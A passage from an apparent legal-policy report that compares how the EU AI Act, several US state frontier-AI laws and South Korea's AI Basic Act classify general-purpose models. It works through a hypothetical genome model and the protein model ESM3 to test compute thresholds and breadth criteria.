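Meyers and colleagues also warn that companies and officials will focus on calculating compute, and perhaps gaming it, when they should be examining the models. Paragraph 20 limits the gaming in principle, because a company that stops training just short of 10^23 FLOP can still have a general-purpose model, but someone has to notice such a model.

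They also doubt that ever larger training runs will remain the main source of progress, but this argument is weaker against the lower threshold. It matters more for the upper tier, where the threshold is supposed to pick out the most advanced models. The lower threshold will miss a growing number of general-purpose models as small ones improve, whether or not larger training runs keep producing gains.

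They suggest the number of users as a better simple threshold, which they consider neutral between technologies and harder to game. This number might indicate how many people a faulty chatbot could affect, but it doesn't measure generality, since even a chess program could have a hundred million users. It is also unknown before release, and it would be a poor guide to misuse, since a single user can be enough to cause harm.

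Amazon and Microsoft, which both have a commercial interest in the rules, were among the organisations that supported the project behind the paper. Its publisher, the think tank CERRE, says that they bear no responsibility for the contents. The arguments about distillation and proxy errors are sound, and readers can check them without having to trust the paper or its supporters.

Most of this criticism concerns compute, but scientific models fail the test mainly because of its list of outputs. The objection about neutrality applies at least as strongly to that list, since Article 3(63) doesn't require a model to produce language, images or video.

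### Legal force and later versions

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the criterion is "not an absolute rule" and that each case needs its own assessment. A court could disregard the compute threshold and decide from the article and recitals alone.

Until it does, the Commission's guidelines matter in practice even though they are not binding, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A provider whose model clearly falls outside the criterion probably faces little risk of enforcement by the AI Office, while a provider whose model meets it has to be ready to explain why the model is an exception.

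Sources differ on when the Commission adopted the guidelines. The law-firm note *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025, but the title of the July document refers only to approving "the content of the draft". Formal adoption reportedly followed on 19 November 2025, under the reference C(2025) 7719. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now offers the text in all 24 official EU languages. The page still carries the July date and lists no revised version, so a later date on a law firm's note or a web page doesn't by itself mean that the criterion has changed.

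In 2026 the AI Office published answers to questions that companies had raised in webinars and consultations. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office uses them to explain how it interprets the definitions and says it has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The answers accompany the guidelines and do not replace them. Formal enforcement began soon after the Commission gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

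The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience with enforcement, court rulings or changes in technology make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It could raise the threshold again or add another kind of output to the list without asking Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

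## How laws outside the EU define general-purpose and foundation models

California, New York and Illinois also use a breadth test in their AI safety laws, but they combine it with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That is a thousand times the European Commission's indicative threshold and ten times the threshold for the EU's upper tier. Connecticut has borrowed the EU's wording for one purpose and California's for another. South Korea's safety duties for the largest AI systems involve no breadth test.

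An example makes these laws easier to compare. Suppose a developer trains a genome model with 40 billion parameters, using about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the weights. The model reads DNA letter by letter. It can estimate how much a mutation would damage a gene and write new stretches of DNA, but it can't hold a conversation. The usual formula gives the amount of training data:

2 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 8.3 trillion letters

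Then suppose the developer trains a successor with a hundred times as much compute, 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It could do this with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data.

The original model has twenty times the compute that the Commission's criterion requires, but it fails the criterion because it generates neither language, as the Commission seems to understand the word, nor images or video from text. The successor fails for the same reason. Either model could come under the EU AI Act only as an exception, if somebody showed that it met the definition in Article 3(63) directly.

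### California's three conditions and one number

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model that is all of the following:

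- "trained on a broad data set";
- "designed for generality of output";
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law's duties apply only to developers of frontier models.

California's three conditions match the European Parliament's 2023 draft almost word for word, including the unusual use of "distinctive". The main difference is that Parliament wrote "broad data at scale", while California gives scale as a number in a separate definition. California kept the conditions about broad data and the developer's design, which the final EU Act dropped.

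The original genome model used a fiftieth of the 10^26 operations that SB 53 requires, so it is excluded without anyone having to decide how general it is.

The successor has twice the required compute, so its status depends on the three conditions. It probably meets the last one, since biologists could adapt it to many tasks, although a strict reader might count them all as genetics. It is less clear whether its data set is "broad", because it contains DNA from a wide range of life, including bacteria, plants, animals and people, but no other type of data. The law doesn't define "broad", and it has no equivalent of the recital in which Parliament said that a foundation model could work with a single type of data.

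"Designed for generality of output" is probably the hardest condition for the successor to meet, because everything it produces is DNA or a score for DNA. The condition also covers what the developer intended to build. A developer that advertised the model as a general tool for all of biology would have a weaker argument that it falls outside the definition than one that had described it from the start as software for studying genes.

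An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered the successor model without any argument about breadth. In the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, one way an AI model could qualify was if its training used more than 10^26 operations. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, the bill as first written would also have required safety tests before release, including a determination that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

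SB 53 therefore excludes narrow models that a compute threshold alone would have included, but the exclusion may not have affected anyone yet. In its 2026 note *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations. Those are presumably large models that handle language and would pass any sensible breadth test. The note cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A scientific model is more likely to be among 200 than among a handful, so the three conditions could start to exclude models within a few years.

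### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different test, requiring more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's. The amended version has the same definition of a foundation model and the same compute threshold as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The codified article takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

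Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties in *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the three conditions and the number. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), counts it as the third state law built on the same template.

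The laws of all three states therefore treat the genome models the same way. The original is excluded because it falls below the 10^26 threshold, and the successor's status depends on whether its data set is broad and whether it was designed for general output. A court in one state could consider a decision from another but wouldn't have to follow it.

The laws differ in some details that could matter to a laboratory:

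- New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university there could release the successor as part of such research without owing any duties. California's definitions contain no such exemption.
- Illinois doesn't count a release as deployment if its main purpose is research on the model itself. This probably covers giving the weights to a group that studies how the model works, but not giving them to biologists who want to study genes with it.
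- California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model". Illinois defines "artificial intelligence" and "foundation model" but not the plain term "artificial intelligence model" that the second definition relies on.

California's legislature says in SB 53 that it combines a breadth test with such a high threshold to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledges that foundation models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. This warning covers only foundation models, so the legislature seems to have had small language models in mind, not highly specialised scientific ones.

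### What a developer owes on release

All three laws require the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The report must contain

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages and types of output that the model supports;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires the framework from 2028, along with yearly independent audits.

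The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things, the first of which is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model outside the definition of a frontier model can't pose a catastrophic risk in this legal sense, just as it can't pose a systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

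In the genome example, suppose a non-profit institute with a budget of $50 million releases the successor and accepts that it is a frontier model. The institute would have to publish the basic transparency report, including a field for supported languages that doesn't suit a genome model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But because of the revenue condition, none of the three laws would require it to find out whether the model could help someone design a dangerous virus. They impose that duty only on large developers, whereas the EU's upper tier imposes it on providers of any size.

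New York's section on violations also limits penalties to large frontier developers, from whom the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A large company that released the successor would have to look for biological dangers, but the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The model could therefore reproduce the published genome of a known virus without adding to catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The exclusion would not cover a new and more dangerous variant, because no database contains it.

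### Open weights under the US laws

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. An open-weight release allows all of these. New York and Illinois use the same words, so publishing the weights triggers the transparency report in all three states. The duties have no open-source exemption like the one in the EU's lower tier, and they are no stricter for open-weight releases, even though those can't be undone.

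Some of these obligations lose their usefulness after an open release. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but this requirement no longer applies once anyone can download the weights. The laws also treat unauthorised access to or modification of the weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Access to published weights is hardly unauthorised, although modifying them in breach of the licence might be.

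A developer must still report harm that results from a catastrophic risk. California gives it 15 days after discovering the incident, and New York and Illinois give it 72 hours once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. A developer that offers its model as an online service can check its logs for signs of misuse. If someone runs a downloaded genome model on a private computer, the developer has no such logs and may learn of the harm from the news.

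The website that hosts the weights doesn't take over any of these duties. Another Davis Wright Tremaine note, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that companies that only host, license, use or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the New York law.

Further training by others is harder to classify. Suppose a biotechnology firm downloads an open language model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and adds 10^24 FLOP of training on virus genomes. The result is arguably a frontier model, since its total compute is above the threshold and it has kept its breadth. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. On the most natural reading the firm's own contribution is a hundred times too small, so it owes nothing for the new version.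 (The EU would reach the same result by a different calculation, because the firm has added far less than a third of the original compute.)

This loophole is more practical than the one for pure genome models, since the firm needs only modest compute. The original developer has to assess its model if its revenue is high enough, but it can't test for abilities that someone else adds later. It can only try to predict how easily somebody could add them.

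### Connecticut's two definitions

Connecticut enacted an AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) contains a definition of foundation models that follows California's and a definition of general-purpose AI that follows the EU's.

Section 2 uses the Californian conditions and the 10^26 threshold to decide which companies must protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees who report serious dangers, and a large frontier developer must set up an anonymous way to report such dangers by January 2027. The duties begin when a developer trains a model, or even intends to train one, so they do not depend on how the developer releases it. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. The section uses the term "frontier model" in its definition of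 catastrophic risk but, unlike the other states' laws, never defines "frontier model".

Connecticut's section 18 copies the main conditions of Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act and its exclusion for models not yet on the market. It leaves out the EU's mention of large amounts of data and self-supervision. In Europe, supporters of including biological models in the definition can cite that language.

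The Connecticut section has no compute threshold, so both versions of the genome model would be classified the same way unless the additional training gave the successor more abilities. The classification would depend on whether competence at many genetic tasks amounts to "significant generality". Connecticut offers no guidelines with a simpler test, so it is unclear whether the model qualifies.

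Section 18 places no release obligations on developers, so whether a model counts as general-purpose has little effect under that section for now. The section sets up a working group of experts and representatives of industry, labour and government to propose legislation on the *use* of general-purpose models.

Sources disagree about whether the term "general-purpose" has an effect elsewhere. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes a duty for developers of general-purpose models to mark synthetic content so that others can detect it. Section 15 of the Act doesn't use the term, and it imposes a marking duty only on providers of systems that generate images, audio or video and have more than a million monthly users. Even if Mondaq is right about a wider duty, that duty would concern labelling and wouldn't require anyone to examine a genome model for danger.

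A 2024 Connecticut bill counted anyone who developed a general-purpose model as a developer, and defined such a model as "any form of artificial intelligence system" that met the EU's conditions (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024). A package of several narrow biological networks might have qualified. The state's 2025 bill changed the definition to a model used by a system, so one of the networks would have had to be general by itself for the package to qualify (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). Neither bill became law.

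### South Korea: compute, novelty and risk

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2025). A tool built on the genome model could fit this definition even if it were useful only in genetics.

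The Act's safety duties apply to what lawyers call high-performance AI. As DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains, a system must meet three conditions together:

- its training compute exceeds a designated threshold;
- it uses cutting-edge technology;
- it carries a level of risk that could significantly affect safety and fundamental rights.

The operator of such a system has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk-management system and report on what it has done. The science ministry can order an operator that breaks these rules to correct or stop the violation. Ignoring the order can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

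South Korea's law leaves the compute threshold to a government decree. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the ministry's notice for the decree set it at 10^26 FLOP or more of cumulative training compute. It is unclear whether that figure has legal force. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the decree of 21 January 2026 omitted the safety provisions announced during drafting. DLA Piper, by contrast, describes the same decree as setting out some of the procedures under the Act, and mentions a further amendment in July 2026. It is therefore safest to treat 10^26 as the threshold the ministry announced. If no decree has set a number, the safety duties probably cannot apply to any system yet.

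If the compute threshold is 10^26, the original genome model isn't covered there, just as it isn't in the United States. The successor meets the threshold, regardless of how general it is. It would still need to count as cutting-edge, which seems likely for one of the largest scientific models in existence, and to pose a significant risk. A model that could help design dangerous viruses would have a fair chance of meeting the risk condition, while a weather model with the same compute probably wouldn't.

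South Korea thus asks about danger where the US states ask about breadth, but only after a system has passed the compute threshold. A small and dangerous model remains outside. (The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.)

The Korean law's separate definition of generative AI could apply to the original genome model. It covers systems that produce text, audio, images "and other outputs" by imitating the structure of their input data. As DLA Piper describes it, the definition has no compute condition and fits a model that writes new DNA after learning from existing DNA. A company offering a product or service based on the model might have to tell users in advance that it uses generative AI and label the results. These disclosures would tell a biologist where a sequence came from but wouldn't make the sequence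 safer.

The effect of an open-weight release is less clear in South Korea. The Act covers both companies that develop and provide AI and companies that build services on other people's AI, and neither Cooley nor DLA Piper mentions an exemption for open weights. But the safety duties concern AI *systems*, so a developer that uploads only weights might argue that the system doesn't exist until somebody else adds the software to run it.

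### The genome example under each law

The table assumes that the developer publishes the weights of both versions and that neither can generate ordinary language.

| Law | Original model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Successor, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Duties if covered, and effect of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's criterion | Drops out at "language, or images or video from text", unless an exception applies | Same result | Documentation and copyright duties, with risk duties in the upper tier. Open-source exemption in the lower tier only |
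| California SB 53 | Drops out at 10^26 | Passes the number; may drop out at "broad data set" or "designed for generality of output" | Transparency report, with risk assessment for large developers. No exemption for open weights |
| New York RAISE Act | Drops out at 10^26 | As in California, unless the university exemption applies | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Drops out at 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus audits of large developers from 2028. Release mainly for research on the model doesn't count |
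| Connecticut, section 2 | Drops out at 10^26 | As in California | Whistleblower protection only; the form of release is irrelevant |
| Connecticut, section 18 | Uncertain at "significant generality" | Same question | None under this section |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Drops out at the announced 10^26 | Passes the number; depends on "cutting-edge" technology and significant risk | Risk management and reporting. No exemption mentioned, but the duties concern systems |

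A hundredfold increase in compute would not change the result under the EU criterion, because the genome model does not produce the kind of output the criterion requires. In the United States, the result would then depend on legal wording that no court has interpreted, rather than on a compute threshold. Under California law, a developer can avoid this uncertainty by staying below 10^26 FLOP, which still allows a scientific model far larger than the one in the example.

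California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favour keeping some kind of compute threshold.

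The review doesn't have to cover the term "foundation model". If the department recommended a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and the legislature agreed, the original genome model would exceed it, and its developer would face the same questions about broad data and general output that the successor raises today. New York's regulator can suggest changes to any part of the state's law in yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois's regulator can do the same from 2029. Connecticut's working group could recommend the first American release obligations based on the EU's definition, or propose a different test.

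## The view that biological foundation models already meet the definition

A biological foundation model is a large model that is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and performs many tasks within biology. The Commission's indicative criterion appears to exclude such models because they usually produce neither language nor pictures. Melissa Hopkins, who works on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the Act can cover them anyway.

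Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, offers the AI Office two arguments. The office could announce that protein and DNA sequences are a kind of "language", which would bring the largest biological models within the criterion in paragraph 17 of the guidelines. Or it could rely on paragraph 20, the exception for models that fail the criterion but are still general, if it accepted that a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. Hopkins wants the office to publish guidance for biological models as a group, because case-by-case decisions could be uneven and would miss any model that nobody brought to its attention.

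In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) want the same outcome but read the current law differently. They assess ESM3, a protein-design model, against the Act and the guidelines and conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

Qureshi and colleagues also think the Commission could classify ESM3 as general-purpose by reading "generality" and "distinct tasks" more broadly. Both sides believe that Article 3(63) could cover biological models, but they disagree about whether the guidelines rule this out.

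### What ESM3 does

The company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in June 2024. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model represents each protein as several parallel strings of symbols, including one for its amino acids, one for its three-dimensional shape and one for its function. A separate network encodes the shape by matching the surroundings of each amino acid to the closest of 4,096 codes.

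The developers hid random parts of all the strings during training, so the finished model can fill in almost any combination of gaps. The same network can therefore

- predict a protein's shape from its amino acids;
- find amino acids that would fold into a given shape;
- label what a protein probably does;
- estimate how much a mutation would damage it;
- write a new protein that meets several requirements at once.

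Hayes and colleagues had the model shorten the digestive enzyme trypsin by a third, from 223 amino acids to 150, and a computer prediction indicated that the working part kept its shape. They also had the model design new fluorescent proteins, which they made in the laboratory. The first 96 designs included one that glowed faintly. A second batch of 96, based on that design, included a protein about as bright as natural ones, although it differed from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions, according to Biohub's *ESM3*.

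### Which version exceeds the threshold

EvolutionaryScale offers all three sizes of ESM3 through an online interface but publishes weights only for ESM3-open, a version of the smallest. Qureshi and colleagues base their analysis on ESM3-open because it is the easiest version for a malicious user to copy and run. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the Commission's threshold.

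That figure belongs to the largest version. Hayes and colleagues list the parameters, tokens and compute for each size, and the usual formula reproduces their numbers:

6 × 98.5 billion × 1.8 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10^24

6 × 1.4 billion × 320 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10^21

A model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to train on about 127 trillion tokens to use 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole data set contains 771 billion unique tokens, so the model would have to go through it about 165 times. The mix-up probably comes from the introduction to the ESM3 paper, which gives the largest version's compute next to the size of the data set.

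The table adds ESM C, a related protein model that the same team developed after ESM3.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Can people download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 small | 1.4 billion | 80 or 320 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 or 2.7 × 10^21 | Less than 3% | Yes, as ESM3-open |
| ESM3 medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | About 25% | No |
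| ESM3 large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 times | No |
| ESM C 6B | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.4 times | Yes |

The correction weakens Hopkins's language argument for ESM3-open, the version that Qureshi and colleagues worry about most. Even if the Commission declared that protein sequences are language, ESM3-open would still fall short of the compute threshold by a factor of at least 37. The criterion would cover only the large version, which stays on the provider's servers.

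This result is awkward for a rule about release. The hosted platform described in Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* restricts keywords and sequences that match controlled pathogens and toxins, but nobody can add such a filter to copies of ESM3-open that people have already downloaded. The Commission could answer that its threshold is supposed to reflect ability rather than access, and that the large version does solve harder design problems, but the duties would still fall on the version that the provider can control most easily.

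EvolutionaryScale took precautions with ESM3-open without any legal duty. It removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data, including those unique to viruses, and deleted the keywords that users could have typed to request viral proteins or toxins. The original download form on EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* required users to promise not to use the model commercially. The company's website now describes the licence as MIT, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. If ESM3-open were a general-purpose AI model, the original licence would have disqualified it from the Act's open-source exemption, but the MIT licence would probably allow it to qualify.

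According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease* (2026), the non-profit research organisation Biohub recruited the EvolutionaryScale team. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced open releases that included the largest ESM C model, whose compute is reported in EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*. A protein model above 10^23 FLOP is now free to download, so the meaning of "language" matters for an open-weight release too.

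But the argument about generality fits ESM C less well than ESM3. ESM C mainly produces a numerical summary of a protein, which other software turns into something useful. To predict a full three-dimensional structure, Biohub combines it with another network in a program called ESMFold2. Hopkins's two arguments would therefore apply to different models. Calling proteins a language would bring ESM3 large and probably ESM C 6B under the definition, while accepting breadth within biology would strengthen the case for every size of ESM3, including the open one.

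### ESM3 under Article 3(63)

Several parts of the definition are easy to apply to ESM3. It is an AI model, although a separate network of 600 to 700 million parameters converts its shape codes into atomic positions, so a strict lawyer might call the pair a system rather than a model. But the developers built the two to work together, and few regulators would want a classification to depend on how a developer divides its software.

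Biological foundation models plainly meet the integration condition, as Qureshi and colleagues say. For example, a drug company can use ESM3 to generate thousands of variants of a protein, rank them with another program and make the best ones in a laboratory.

Even ESM3-open has enough parameters to look general under recital 98, although its training used less than 3% of the compute in the Commission's criterion. Its training data are less clearly "a large amount", since the smallest version was trained on at most 320 billion tokens, which is large for a protein dataset but small compared with datasets of internet text.

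There is good evidence that the large version of ESM3 is competent. Hayes and colleagues tested how accurately it predicts protein shapes, and it scored 0.895 out of 1, against 0.865 for ESMFold, a program built for that purpose. ESM3-open did slightly worse than ESMFold. If "competently" means about as well as specialised software, the large version meets the standard on this task and ESM3-open comes close. Neither needs retraining to switch tasks, so the doubt about models that become capable only after fine-tuning does not apply to them.

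A model must also reach the market in the course of a commercial activity. Hopkins treats ESM3 large as a commercial product available in the EU, which seems right if a company is selling access to drug developers. This is less clear now that a non-profit runs the platform. Free supply can still be commercial, but a non-profit that gives a model to scientists might argue that it isn't engaged in commerce. If ESM3 is covered, its provider has until August 2027 to comply because the model was released in 2024.

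The whole dispute depends on the remaining criteria, "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks". *Risky Business*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), does not address these criteria when it counts biological design tools as part of the "generative AI" that EU rules cover. ESM3 is certainly generative, but that does not by itself make it *general-purpose* AI, which is the category the Act uses.

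### Whether a protein sequence is language

Hopkins points out that the guidelines require a model to "generate language" but don't specify human language. The guidelines mention "natural language" only in an example. ESM3 reads and writes strings of amino acids whose order determines what the protein does, much as the order of words determines what a sentence means. Its developers call it a language model, and NVIDIA has used the phrase "language of life" for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

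A better argument is that the European Commission counts computer code as text, so "language" must mean more than the languages people speak. On that reading, strings of amino acids might count too.

However, the Commission chose language as a criterion because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Programmers write code for people as well as machines to read, and coding models have usually learned from a good deal of English. A protein sequence can't express a question or a legal argument. Qureshi and colleagues conclude from the Commission's explanation that the Commission meant human language, which is the more natural reading.

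Engineers also use "language model" to mean a network that predicts symbols in a string, and they can turn nearly anything into such a string. ESM3 represents three-dimensional protein shapes this way. Weather maps could be converted too, and chess moves already have a written notation. If every learnable string counted as language, the condition about outputs would exclude almost nothing. In its chess example, the Commission assumes that a chess model generates no text, which makes sense only if "text" excludes strings of moves.

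A more literal argument, which neither Hopkins nor Qureshi and colleagues make, is that ESM3 handles some English. Hayes and colleagues trained it with 68,103 keywords that describe what proteins do, such as "hydrolase", a large class of enzymes. Users can include these keywords in a request, and the model can produce them as labels for a protein. So Qureshi and colleagues overstate the case when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage.

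A lawyer could technically argue that ESM3 large already generates language, because it produces keywords from a fixed list, and even the poor speech of the Commission's sound-effects generator meets the criterion. The argument is not very convincing, because the keywords are far from conversation and add little to what the model can do.

Even if this point were accepted, biological foundation models could still fall outside the definition, because paragraph 20 also excludes narrow models. The provider of ESM3 would argue that its model is narrow, as a company selling transcription software would, and the Commission would have to decide whether protein science is narrow.

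### Many tasks within one field

The argument from paragraph 20 depends on domain-internal breadth, the ability to perform many different tasks within one field but not across fields. Hopkins argues that ESM3 has the same three strengths the Commission attributes to language models. In her view, ESM3 communicates in protein language, stores a great deal of biological knowledge, and reasons across sequence, structure and function.

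The comparison is loose because, although ESM3 stores knowledge about proteins, "reasoning" is the developers' word for predicting one property from others, and the model's communication consists of sequences, shapes and labels. The list of tasks is stronger evidence, since ESM3 uses one set of weights to predict a structure, find a sequence for it and score mutations, tasks for which biologists have traditionally used separate programs.

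A model's generality depends on the variety of things people can do with its predictions. ESM3 only fills in missing parts of proteins, but that alone doesn't make it narrow, just as people don't call a chatbot narrow because it only predicts the next token.

Qureshi and colleagues doubt that the guidelines allow this reading. The Commission's examples of excluded models include one for "physical systems", which they consider a close match for ESM3. But the example doesn't settle whether such a model is still excluded if it can perform a wide set of tasks.

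They also argue that a model with no human language plainly can't qualify, since the music generator doesn't qualify even though it sings in human language. This doesn't follow, because the Commission excluded the music generator for performing too few tasks, and paragraph 20 expressly allows a model without language to qualify if it can perform enough of them.

Hopkins also overreaches in suggesting that even narrow biological models should count as general-purpose when they combine well. For example, a model that writes viral genomes can feed its output to another that predicts how harmful a virus would be, and together they may be able to do far more than either can alone. Hopkins compares such models with image generators, but the Commission credited image generators for the variety of pictures a single model can make, not for what other programs do afterwards. Under Article 3(63), combining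 well is evidence of easy integration, which is only one of the conditions. If combining well were enough, a program that forecasts rain would become general-purpose once someone connected it to a flood model.

There is a respectable case under paragraph 20 that ESM3 meets the definition, and it is strongest for the large version. In practice, though, somebody has to make that case. The European Commission's online summary presents the criterion as if it were the definition, so a protein laboratory that reads the summary will reasonably conclude that it has no obligations.

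### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

Even if ESM3 is general-purpose, its provider would have to look for dangerous capabilities only if the model were also in the upper tier. Training the large version used about a ninth of the 10^25 FLOP that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, so it would enter that tier only if the Commission designated it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including a model's parameters, data, training compute, and inputs and outputs. Qureshi and colleagues emphasise that the annex gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output.

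Supporters of coverage see this as a sign of what lawmakers wanted. The example might seem pointless if no model built for biological sequences could ever qualify, and lawyers try not to read words in a statute as pointless. Qureshi and colleagues add that recital 110 includes lower barriers to weapons development among the Act's concerns.

But the example has a use even if every pure protein model falls outside the Act. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ordinary text and also on millions of protein sequences. The chatbot is general-purpose because of the text, and the Commission would have an obvious reason to examine what it can do with proteins. The annex's opening words, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, support this reading. They concern how the Commission determines that "a general-purpose AI model" has capabilities or an impact equivalent to the upper tier's. The Commission therefore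 reaches the list only after deciding that the model is general-purpose.

According to a recital reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, thresholds for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality" as well as of capabilities and risk, so generality remains relevant even in the upper tier.

The annex most likely describes models already found to be general, so it can't make a narrow model count as general. It does help Hopkins in one respect, because it shows that lawmakers did not regard biological sequences as outside Chapter V, which counters the view that the chapter concerns only text, sound and pictures.

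Designation would bring its own difficulties. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 has high-impact capabilities because it is at the frontier of protein design and could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. The Act, however, defines such capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, not by the harm they could do. The European Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so a model from June 2024 becomes harder to designate every year. (Its provider could also ask for a reassessment six months after designation.)

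The timing of designation matters most for models with open weights. When the Commission designates a model on the basis of Annex XIII, the additional duties begin once the Commission informs the provider. If the weights are already public by then, the provider has to assess a model it can no longer withdraw.

### Chess and the weather

The best objection to counting breadth within a single domain is that almost any large model may then qualify as general-purpose. A chess program can choose moves, judge positions, solve puzzles and find a player's mistakes. A weather model can predict temperature, wind and rain, and fill in gaps in old records. If five tasks within protein science make ESM3 general-purpose, these models may qualify too, since a developer could list as many tasks for either.

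One reply is that the tasks must differ in kind. Solving a chess puzzle and choosing a move in a game are much the same task, since both start from a position and end with a good move. Predicting a protein's shape and designing an enzyme have different starting points and results. Researchers also check them differently, comparing the predicted shape with laboratory measurements but making the enzyme to see whether it works. Requiring tasks to differ in kind rules out chess programs fairly well, but it is less effective at ruling out a large weather model that also sharpens coarse maps, reconstructs past storms and estimates air pollution.

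Supporters could instead point to the variety of products that use proteins, from medicines to industrial enzymes and crops. Weather models are just as general by that measure, because airlines, farmers, power companies and insurers all depend on forecasts.

A more promising distinction is between predicting and making. A weather model estimates what the atmosphere will do, while ESM3 can write proteins that have never existed. Recital 99 also gives weight to flexible generation of content. However, the music generator in the Commission's example can produce endless new songs and is still narrow if it can only make music. Supporters would have to add that proteins, once made, do very different things. One might break down plastic, another might glow and a third might block a receptor on a cancer cell, whereas people mostly listen to songs. Together with the requirement that tasks differ in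 kind, this is probably the best available answer. It would also count models that design materials or small molecules as general-purpose, which supporters may accept.

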